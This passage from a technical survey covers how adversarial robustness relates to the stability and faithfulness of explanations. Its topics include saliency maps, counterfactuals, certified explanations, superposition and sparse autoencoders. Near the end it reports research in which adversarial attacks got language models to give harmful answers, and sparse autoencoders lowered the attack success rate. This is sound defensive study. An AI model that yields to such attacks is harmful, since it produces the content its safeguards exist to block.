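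Large images make the problem worse. An attacker can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction moves $s$, and the effects add up. If the weight vector keeps the same length and is spread evenly over the pixels, an attacker can move $s$ ten times as far in an image with 100 times as many pixels. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that explanations of small CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to disturb than those of ImageNet photographs.

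### Flattening the network

The bound suggests three remedies, which Dombrowski and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They shrank the weights during training (a common technique called weight decay), replaced ReLU with softplus, and penalised the Hessian directly:

$$\min_\theta \; L_0(\theta) + \zeta \sum_{x \in D} \|\mathcal{H}_\theta(x)\|^2$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary training loss, $\mathcal{H}_\theta(x)$ is the Hessian and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They estimated the penalty from the Hessian's effect on a few random vectors, because computing every second derivative would take one backward pass per pixel.

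Each remedy made explanations more stable, and the combination worked best. The table gives the average correlation between a picture's map and the map of the same picture with random noise added, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. A correlation of 1 means the pattern did not change.

| Explanation method | Ordinary network | All three remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
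| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Moderate settings reduced accuracy only slightly, and some weight decay improved it, but strong settings made the networks noticeably worse. The test used random noise, so it doesn't show how well these networks would withstand deliberate manipulation.

Guided backpropagation's high score is not a good reason to choose it. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in a network's higher layers, the method's maps barely changed, so the maps may be stable only because they mostly trace the outlines in the picture.

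### Guaranteed limits

Remedies that work against known manipulations may fail against better ones. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculates a limit that no manipulation of a given size can exceed. The method starts with a range for each input number and works out the range of values that each unit in the network could take. It then does the same for the backward pass that computes the gradient, which gives a lowest and highest possible value for each slope.

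Suppose Anna's income and savings points could each be off by 0.1. Her income is then between 0.9 and 1.1 and her savings between 2.9 and 3.1, so $x_1 - x_2$ is always negative and the ReLU stays off. Her gradient must be $(1, 0)$, so the lender can guarantee her explanation. For Bob, the same margin puts $x_1 - x_2$ anywhere from $-0.3$ to $0.1$. The ReLU may be on or off, so the calculation only places each slope between 0 and 1, which guarantees nothing useful.

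The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary predictions. Its ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide, so a failure to certify an explanation does not prove that it is unstable. Wicker and colleagues also used the width of the ranges as a penalty during training. They report that only this training method produced networks with certified explanations on all six of their datasets, which included financial tables and medical images. On a toy problem, however, an extreme penalty produced a linear classifier. Its explanation was the same for every input, but its straight boundary could not separate the two curved groups.

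The guarantee covers gradients. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues extend certification to any attribution method, including those that treat the network as a black box. They simplify and smooth the attribution maps, so their guarantee applies to the smoothed map rather than the original.

### Stability from ordinary training

Developers may be able to get much of this stability without a special penalty. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small batches of examples. Their only change was to raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

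Training with large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $5w^2$, with a curvature of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step takes the weight to the minimum. With 0.25, each step multiplies the weight by $-1.5$, so it overshoots the minimum and lands further away. Training with large steps therefore tends to end where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions about the end of training, that this also lowers the curvature with respect to the input.

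They tested the idea on ImageNette with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention to weight each patch. Sensitivity in the table measures how far a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can turn the gradient, from 0 for no turn to about 2 for a complete reversal.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
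|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The higher learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which was of the kind Ross and Doshi-Velez used and made training roughly four times slower. The transformer had less room to improve because its gradients were already fairly stable.

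A higher learning rate can make a transformer's gradients more stable, but this benefit often disappears when people use its attention weights as the explanation instead. Most transformers compute these weights with softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose two image patches have scores of 0.1 and 0. Their shares are 52% and 48%, and if a small change to the image swaps the scores, each share moves by only about 5 points. If the scores are fifty times larger, 5 and 0, the shares are 99% and 1%, and a swap reverses the explanation. A higher learning rate tends to enlarge the weights that produce the scores, so it can make attention less stable.

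To check that the normalisation was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. Higher learning rates then made attention more stable too, although this depended heavily on the activation function. A developer who made this change could not reuse the learned parameters of an existing softmax model. The experiments used small image collections and networks trained from scratch, so the results may not apply to large pretrained models.

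### What stability can cost

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on any measure of stability, whatever its content. A letter that gives every rejected applicant the same reason is one example. The ResNet-50 given a smoother activation after training comes close to this case. Its sensitivity was 0.00, but its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

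Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that milder forms of smoothing can also make an explanation less faithful. They prove a trade-off between stability and faithfulness for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, and support it with experiments on six explanation methods. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, report a similar trade-off, but they measured how stable saliency maps are when the network is trained on a different sample of data.

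Bob's case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the lender keeps its model but replaces the ReLU with a softplus of sharpness 1 when it computes explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2019 and proved that, for a one-layer network, it amounts to averaging the gradient over random noise. Bob's explanation changes from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.52, 0.48)$, and after the tenth of a point moves to income it is $(0.48, 0.52)$. The explanation is now stable, but it gives savings nearly half the weight even though a little more savings would not raise Bob's actual score.

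The smoothed explanation is exact for a smoothed model that the lender does not use. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) makes the same objection to SmoothGrad, which removes fine detail by explaining a substitute for the network. The lender could avoid this by also using the smoothed model for its decisions. It would then need a new approval threshold, because Bob's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.36.

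Yeh and colleagues reply that a moderate amount of smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. They call an explanation $\phi$ unfaithful to the extent that it mispredicts the effect of changing the input by some random amount $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(\langle r, \phi\rangle - (f(x) - f(x - r))\big)^2\Big]$$

Bob's case shows how both sides can be right. If he loses half a point of savings, his score falls by 0.4. The plain gradient predicts no fall, and the smoothed one predicts 0.24. If he loses half a point of income, his score falls by 0.5, which the plain gradient predicts exactly, while the smoothed one predicts only 0.26. Averaged over the two changes, the squared error is 0.08 for the plain gradient and 0.04 for the smoothed one. But if he loses only 0.05 of either, the plain gradient predicts the effect on his score exactly and the smoothed one does not. Smoothing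 makes the explanation more accurate for large changes but less accurate for small ones, so a lender has to decide which changes its explanation is about.

In the experiments of Yeh and colleagues on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the instability of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and the error from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, it also made the maps more stable but hardly changed the error. They measured faithfulness by making large changes to the image, which favours smoothing. Too much smoothing brings any explanation closer to a constant, which is uninformative.

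### When adversarial training helps

Tan and Tian also prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically has stable explanations. If robustness means only distance to the decision boundary, the wavy function is infinitely robust, yet its gradient is unstable. The result must therefore depend on a stricter property, such as a limit on how fast the function itself can change.

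Adversarial training often brings some of that smoothness. It lowered sensitivity in both networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested, though for the ResNet-50 it helped less than a higher learning rate did. Bhusal and colleagues found that it made maps more stable against random noise, although their output-side measure got worse. On text, however, adversarial training sometimes made word rankings less stable under attack.

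In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested deliberate manipulation by trying to make one picture's explanation map match another's, then measuring the distance left between the two maps. On CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training left more distance, which suggests more stable explanations. But the maps also started further apart, which may explain why more distance remained.

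The results are less consistent when measured as a fraction of the starting distance. For a ResNet-18, the manipulation closed 56% of the distance after ordinary training and 32% after adversarial training. For a smaller network, it closed 40% after ordinary training and 59% after adversarial training. So adversarial training seems to have made the ResNet-18 more resistant to the manipulation and the smaller network less resistant.

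Chen and colleagues then added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the map under random noise. The smaller network's accuracy under attack stayed at about 35% in both versions, but the remaining distance to the target map was 1.3 units when changes were penalised and 7.6 when they were rewarded. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly linked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the version trained to keep its maps steady got the lower score. Its maps were probably just smaller or more alike, and therefore close to any target from the start. The manipulation closed a similar share of the distance in both versions, 64% when changes were penalised and 60% when they were rewarded.

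Adversarial training is least likely to help where the model is already confident and correct. If every applicant to the lender with the wavy model deserved approval, the usual classification loss would be below 0.01 for every input, with or without an attacker. Training would therefore do little to flatten the waves, so the gradient would keep changing sign.

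## How does a counterfactual explanation differ from an adversarial example?

Counterfactual explanations avoid the problem with the wavy model's gradient because they report only changes that alter the decision. The EU's highest court has suggested such explanations as one way to explain automated credit scoring. But attackers who create adversarial examples also look for changes that alter the decision.

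Anna has 1 income point and 3 savings points, and the nearest input that would get her the loan is $(2, 3)$. The lender could use this input to explain its refusal by telling her that she would have got the loan with one more income point. An applicant who wanted to cheat could use the same input by adding an income point to the form. The lender and the cheating applicant both need to find the smallest change that alters the decision, which is the problem that defines prediction robustness. So making a model more robust at a rejected application moves the nearest approval further from the applicant.

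### Few changes or many

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the score the person wants and $d$ measures the size of the change. They raise $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$. They also start the search from several random points, and the different answers can serve as alternative explanations.

They describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but see two practical differences. Most attacks make small changes to many inputs, while people more easily understand a change to one or two. Attacks on image networks also tend to produce pictures slightly outside the space of real images, while an explanation should describe a situation that could occur.

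The choice of distance largely determines how many inputs change. Suppose a lender's score is three times the income points plus four times the savings points, and an applicant is 10 short of approval. The smallest change in straight-line distance is 1.2 more income points and 1.6 more savings points. If the distance is instead the sum of the sizes of the changes, the smallest is 2.5 more savings points and no change in income. Wachter and colleagues recommend using a sum, with each change divided by the feature's typical spread in the data so that features on different scales are comparable.

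They tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. For five students, they searched for changes that would have led to an average prediction. With straight-line distance, the answers included a race of 0.3 and a race of $-0.4$. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search returned impossible grade averages such as $-1.6$ and 8.4. With the distance they recommended, the first student's counterfactual changed only the exam score, from 39 to 34.

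For both Black students, the counterfactual changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not prove that a prediction was independent of race, because it includes only some of the features that a decision depends on.

### Whether the new decision is correct

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the choice of distance measure cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because it depends on the user's goal. An attacker may prefer a realistic change, and someone may look for a counterfactual to learn how to deceive the system, in which case an imperceptible change is useful. In his view, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier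 that labels every handwritten digit correctly would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples.

A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If a lender's counterfactual changed an applicant's gender as well as her salary, she might think that gender mattered even if changing the salary alone would have changed the decision.

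This also explains why the same search tends to produce counterfactual explanations for loan forms but adversarial examples for photographs. Real photographs fill so little of the space of possible images that the nearest input with a different label probably lies where the network had no training examples and its labels are unreliable. A loan form has few features, and they are related in simpler ways, so a small change more often describes another believable applicant.

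Freiesleben's test is hard to apply to lending, though, because nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would repay, whereas a person can see whether a picture shows a 3 or a 9. In his example, a bank would have approved a woman's loan if she had earned €5,000 more and had one fewer loan, but also if she had claimed two more pets than she has. If the model really does favour pet owners, "with two more pets, you would have got the loan" is a faithful explanation, but she could also use it to trick the bank. The fault lies in the model, and hiding the effect of pets would make the explanation more plausible but less informative.

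Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the search methods themselves. For a linear score with weights $w$, the shortest change that raises the score by $m$ is

$$r = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With weights $(3, 4)$ and a shortfall of 10, this gives the same change as before, $(1.2, 1.6)$. They showed that, with suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks all return this change. For a network that is only approximately linear, they derived limits on how far apart the methods' results can be, which are tighter for inputs near the decision boundary.

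They then trained networks on COMPAS data and on census records, ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared an explanation method and an attack that both use a generative model to stay close to realistic data. These two agreed even more closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 1.00. The correlation was only 0.63 to 0.74 when one method stayed close to realistic data and the other did not. So the rankings depended more on whether a method stayed close to realistic data than on whether it was designed for explanation or attack.

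Pawelczyk and colleagues let every method change every feature, so their comparison left out a difference that matters to applicants. A lender's software would normally hold features such as age fixed, because people cannot lower their age, but an attacker who can type anything into a form has no reason to do so.

### Why robust models have more realistic counterfactuals

An ordinary image network changes its decision after changes that no person can see. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, conclude that robustness is necessary for useful counterfactual pictures, unless a separate generative model constrains the search. They allow a fixed amount of change $\varepsilon$ and look for the image that makes the network most confident of a target class $t$:

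$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\|z - x\| \le \varepsilon} \; p_t(z)$$

With an ordinary network, the confidence rose immediately, but only noise appeared. With robust networks, cats gained pointed ears, deer gained antlers and cars gained wheels. A person might agree with such a picture's new label, so by Freiesleben's test it is no longer an adversarial example.

Augustin and colleagues also developed a method called RATIO, which combines adversarial training with a second task. It trains the network to give every class the same probability on unrelated images, even after the worst small change to the image. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The attack moves each image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5, and the radius is the distance they used in training.

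| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% |

The researchers judged the pictures by eye. For ordinary test photographs, the counterfactuals from plain adversarial training looked about as good as those from RATIO. RATIO's extra task helped mainly on unrelated images, where adversarially trained networks became confident before any recognisable feature had appeared. Recognisable features emerged at a distance of only 1.0, so the researchers doubt that training for robustness beyond that distance is worthwhile.

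Counterfactuals have one advantage over saliency maps, which is that anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered picture and confirm that the decision changes. The decision still changes if robust training makes the counterfactual look more realistic, so in this narrow sense the picture becomes more plausible without becoming less faithful.

### Does this work for tables?

In his bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured how realistic counterfactuals were instead of judging them by eye. He generated counterfactuals for ordinary and adversarially trained networks and calculated their average distance from the 100 most similar real examples of the target class. A smaller distance means a more realistic counterfactual. He stopped some searches just past the decision boundary and let others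 continue until the network's preference for the target class levelled off.

On MNIST, robust networks did better both just past the boundary, where the figure fell from 0.44 to 0.41 with the strongest adversarial training, and in the longer search, where it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. On a table of Californian housing data, the figure fell from 1.67 to 1.20 at the boundary but rose from 2.36 to 2.76 in the longer search. Accuracy on the housing data also fell, from 86% to 77%. A lender would normally offer the smallest sufficient change, so the boundary result is more relevant. It favours robust training, but it comes from a single table and a very small network.

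Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the network is still learning and use them to correct it. Leaving out a term that stops the scores from growing without limit, their loss is

$$L_\theta(x, y) + \lambda_1 \big(f_t(x') - f_t(x^+)\big) + \lambda_2\, L_\theta(x'', y)$$

$x'$ is a finished counterfactual for class $t$, and $x^+$ is a real example of that class. The second term penalises the network if it gives the counterfactual a higher score for class $t$ than it gives the real example. Training therefore makes an unrealistic route to approval less effective, and later searches have to find a better one. In the third term, $x''$ is an unfinished counterfactual in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. The network must still give it the original label, as in adversarial training. Altmeyer and colleagues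 thus get both counterfactuals and adversarial examples from one search and, unlike Freiesleben, distinguish them by the size of the change.

The method can also protect a feature such as age. Before comparing the counterfactual with the real example, the researchers give both the same age, so the network has to tell them apart by other features. They prove that this makes a linear classifier rely relatively less on the protected feature, under assumptions about how the data is distributed.

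They tested the method on nine datasets. The largest fall in implausibility, 94% on one of their two measures, came from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The table shows results for the four real tabular datasets, compared with networks trained in the ordinary way. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the target class, and cost is the total change it requires with age held fixed. The last two columns show how often the search found a counterfactual, also with age fixed.

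| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Found, ordinary training | Found, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% | 70% |
| Californian housing | −11% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% | 97% |

The figures for the size of the changes cover only counterfactuals that the search found. On the credit card data, it found none for about a quarter of the cases, and the ones it found required larger changes. Altmeyer and colleagues expect this, because their method rules out small but unrealistic changes, and they note that a longer search would find more counterfactuals. A rejected customer might still prefer an odd suggestion to none, provided the bank would honour it.

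Protecting age also had uneven results. According to integrated gradients, the credit card network stopped using age, but the network for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, became more sensitive to it. Even where the protection works, the network may use another feature as a proxy for age. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that a lender could misuse the method to make decisions depend on the features that disadvantaged applicants find hardest to change.

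Counterfactual training made the networks more robust on all the real datasets, against both one-step and 40-step attacks. Accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially only on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. When the researchers used the adversarial term without the second term, counterfactuals for the real tabular datasets still became more plausible. This agrees with Senthilkumar's boundary result and suggests that the benefit of robustness extends beyond images.

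### Explanations with a logical guarantee

The links between attacks and explanations described so far depend on the model and the search method, but another link is exact and follows from logic alone. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job ($x_1$) and either savings ($x_2$) or a guarantor ($x_3$). The rule is "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)", so an applicant with all three, $(1, 1, 1)$, gets the loan.

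A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. For this applicant, the smallest sufficient sets are $\{1, 2\}$ (a job and savings) and $\{1, 3\}$ (a job and a guarantor). Either set explains why the applicant got the loan.

Some sets of features can flip the decision when only those features change. The smallest such sets are $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, so the applicant would have been refused without the job, or without both the savings and the guarantor. An adversarial example always changes a set that can flip the decision.

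Every sufficient set must share at least one feature with every set that can flip the decision. Otherwise, all the features in one of those flipping sets would be free to change, and the decision could flip. The set $\{1, 2\}$ shares 1 with $\{1\}$ and 2 with $\{2, 3\}$, while $\{1, 3\}$ shares 1 with $\{1\}$ and 3 with $\{2, 3\}$. These are the only minimal sets that share a feature with both. Likewise, $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$ are the only minimal sets that share a feature with both $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$. Someone who knows all the minimal sets of one type can therefore work out all those of the other.

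Proving that a set of features is sufficient is hard for a neural network, because the proof has to cover every possible value of the other features. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that earlier methods could handle only networks with about 20 ReLU units. The paper makes the problem easier by considering only inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A set is then sufficient if no adversarial example within that distance has the same values as the original for the features in the set, which existing robustness checkers can test.

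Their basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If the checker finds an adversarial example, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Otherwise the feature stays free. In the loan example, if all three features may change:

- Freeing the job allows a refusal at $(0, 1, 1)$, so the job stays fixed.
- Freeing the savings allows no refusal, because the guarantor is enough.
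- Freeing the guarantor as well allows a refusal at $(1, 0, 0)$, so the guarantor stays fixed.

The result is $\{1, 3\}$. If the algorithm had tried the guarantor before the savings, it would have found $\{1, 2\}$. The algorithm needs one check per feature, and if a check takes too long, it keeps that feature fixed. The final set is then still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

Huang and Marques-Silva ran this on 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, using the Marabou checker. Each network had 300 ReLU units, about fifteen times the earlier limit, but only five input features. Photographs have thousands of inputs, and each input would need its own check on a much larger network.

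The distance limit also changes what the explanation covers. If only one of the loan applicant's features may change, losing the job is the only way to lose the loan, so $\{1\}$ is sufficient. If a model is robust to every change within $\varepsilon$, no feature has to stay fixed and the smallest sufficient set is empty, which is correct but useless to an applicant. A larger $\varepsilon$ would give a more informative answer, but in these experiments doubling it slowed the calculation.

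### When similar people need opposite advice

A person who receives an explanation may want to know which way to change an input, and may also expect similar people to get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both for every model. They ask very little of it. Whenever a person can reach a satisfactory result by changing the input by at most $\delta$, the attribution must point towards some such result:

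$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some satisfactory } y \text{ within reach}$$

The attribution may have any length, and if several directions would work, it may point in any of them. Second, it must be continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the input changes gradually.

One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. The website accepts the picture if $x$ is at least 1 or at most $-1$, and the user can change $x$ by up to 1.

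At $x = 0.1$, the user can reach 1 but not $-1$, so the attribution must be positive. At $x = -0.1$, the user can reach only $-1$, so it must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. But every user in that range has at least one way to get the picture accepted, and an attribution of zero doesn't tell the user which way to move. So no continuous attribution can help all of these users. The nearest counterfactual always helps, but it jumps from 1 to $-1$ as $x$ passes zero.

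SmoothGrad does the opposite. If the model's score is $x^2$, the averaged gradient is $2x$, which is continuous and points in the right direction everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it is zero and indicates no direction. The conflict disappears if users can change $x$ by only 0.9, because those near zero then cannot get their pictures accepted. The attribution can therefore pass through zero without failing any user who could have got a picture accepted.

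The theorem covers any measure of success that depends only on the model's scores before and after the change, as long as the user sometimes has to change something to succeed. For every such measure, some continuous model causes the conflict, but many models do not. With a linear score, for example, the same direction helps everyone. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving more than one explanation, so the website could tell users that either a lighter or a darker background would work.

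### Attribution scores and the effect of a change

Some common attribution methods can also fail to show which direction of change helps, even for a single person. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs.

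Two hypothetical lenders score applicants only on income. The first lender's score is half the income, $x/2$. The second lender's score equals income up to 1.5 and then falls as $3 - x$. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 1 with both lenders, and an income of 0 scores 0 with both. With a baseline of 0, completeness therefore requires the attribution for income to be 1 in each case. Yet a little more income would raise the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second.

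Bilodeau and colleagues prove that two models can give a feature the same attribution score, whatever that score is, and still behave in opposite ways in a region around the input. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot do better than random guessing at whether raising the feature would help. The result holds only if the possible models include functions that bend often enough, as deep networks can. The baseline must also lie outside the region, so that the models have room to differ between the baseline and the input.

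The result concerns the worst case over a wide range of models. If an applicant knows that a lender's score never falls as income rises, a positive attribution for income is more informative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), however, proves a different impossibility result even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 for the first lender and $-1$ for the second, so it correctly shows the effect of a small raise. For a larger raise, the lender can run the model again with the new income.

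## Does the link hold for language models?

The results on images do not carry over directly to language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or parts of words). A pixel can change by as little as 1/255, but the smallest change to a text usually means replacing a whole token. Even that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example when "approve" becomes "refuse", and then the output ought to change. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so researchers can compute gradients, but a small step along a gradient rarely leads to another real token. The gradient also has no outline that a person could recognise.

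The explanations differ too. Researchers often interpret a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an output, while users often just read the reasons the model writes.

### More features than dimensions

Activations would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations:

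$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + b$$

$h$ is the list of $n$ activations in a layer, $f_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the current input, and $b$ is a constant. At most $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if the number of features $k$ is larger than $n$, some of their directions must overlap. This causes little trouble as long as few features are present at once.

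Suppose the directions of 50 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "dog" by 0.1. If three of them are fully present, the reading for "dog" rises by 0.3, and the network can learn to subtract 0.3 to cancel this. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. Subtracting 0.3 still leaves 0.7, so the network registers a dog that is not there.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that such interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. If they are right, robustness and interpretability are linked, because a network with less overlap would be harder to fool and easier to interpret. It would also have less capacity, since superposition lets a small network function like a larger one.

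Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units, then try to reconstruct them. A network packs more features into the same units when the features are rarer, so they could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and the networks trained this way had about half as much interference between features. They were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

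Nobody can count the features in a real network directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it, and treat the active entries as the concepts present in the input.

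The more robust a ResNet-18 image network was, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its activations. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active entries in the last layer from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the better reconstruction other than reduced superposition. But a robust network may discard the faint patterns that ordinary networks rely on. It would then have fewer features to reconstruct, even if superposition had never caused ordinary networks' vulnerability. To rule this out, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real network and see whether it became more robust, and no method for doing so exists yet.

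These experiments did not involve language models. A direct test would be to train the same language model with and without adversarial training and compare how well people can explain each version. The earlier comparisons on text classifiers are the closest to such a test, and their results were mixed.

### Unstable concept readings

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder gives similar readings for similar texts. They took the $k$ most active concepts for the original text and for the altered one, and measured the share that the two sets have in common:

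$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

The texts were short, typically 5 to 30 tokens, and the researchers changed or added a single token. They used three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When they searched for the most disruptive token, the overlap with the original reading fell to roughly 20–30%. When they aimed for the reading of an unrelated text, they could nearly double the overlap with it. In most settings they could also switch more than 60% of the individual concepts they selected, and about 90% when turning a concept off.

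Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66–73% and never switched any of the selected concepts on or off.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks hardly affected the language model itself. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a text's general topic or tone from the model's activations, and its accuracy fell by at most 4.5 percentage points after the attacks. But the activations may have moved a long way in directions that this classifier ignores, so some of the instability could come from the model, as it did in Bob's case. The overlap measure also exaggerates small changes, because a concept that drops from just above the cut-off to just below it counts as lost.

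An interpretation that holds for one kind of text may also fail for another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat conversations but that did not work on ordinary web text.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder can make a model's behaviour more robust. They inserted one into a middle layer of each of six models while the models were running, so that later layers received the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the original activations. They measured how often attacks got the models to produce harmful answers. The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for a gradient-based attack, and from 19.35% to 9.7% for a gradient-free one. The attackers could adapt to the autoencoder, and gradients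 still passed through it, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain the result.

This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, because a model's behaviour can become harder to manipulate while the list of active concepts remains unstable. It does not show that interpretability caused the improvement. The protection may come simply from discarding information. In one model, attacks developed without the autoencoder succeeded 21.2% of the time when about 310 concepts could be active, and 0.9% of the time when only about 11 could. Discarding too much information also harms ordinary performance. A compressing layer with no interpretable concepts would be a useful control.

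### Testing an explanation by damaging the model

Autoencoders describe what a layer has computed, but not how the model's weights computed it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights themselves into simple pieces and explain the model's output on any input by listing the few pieces it needs to produce that output. They consider the list faithful only if the model still produces the output when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including the most damaging one.

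For a single table of weights $W$, split into pieces $u_c v_c^{\top}$ that add up to it, the test looks for

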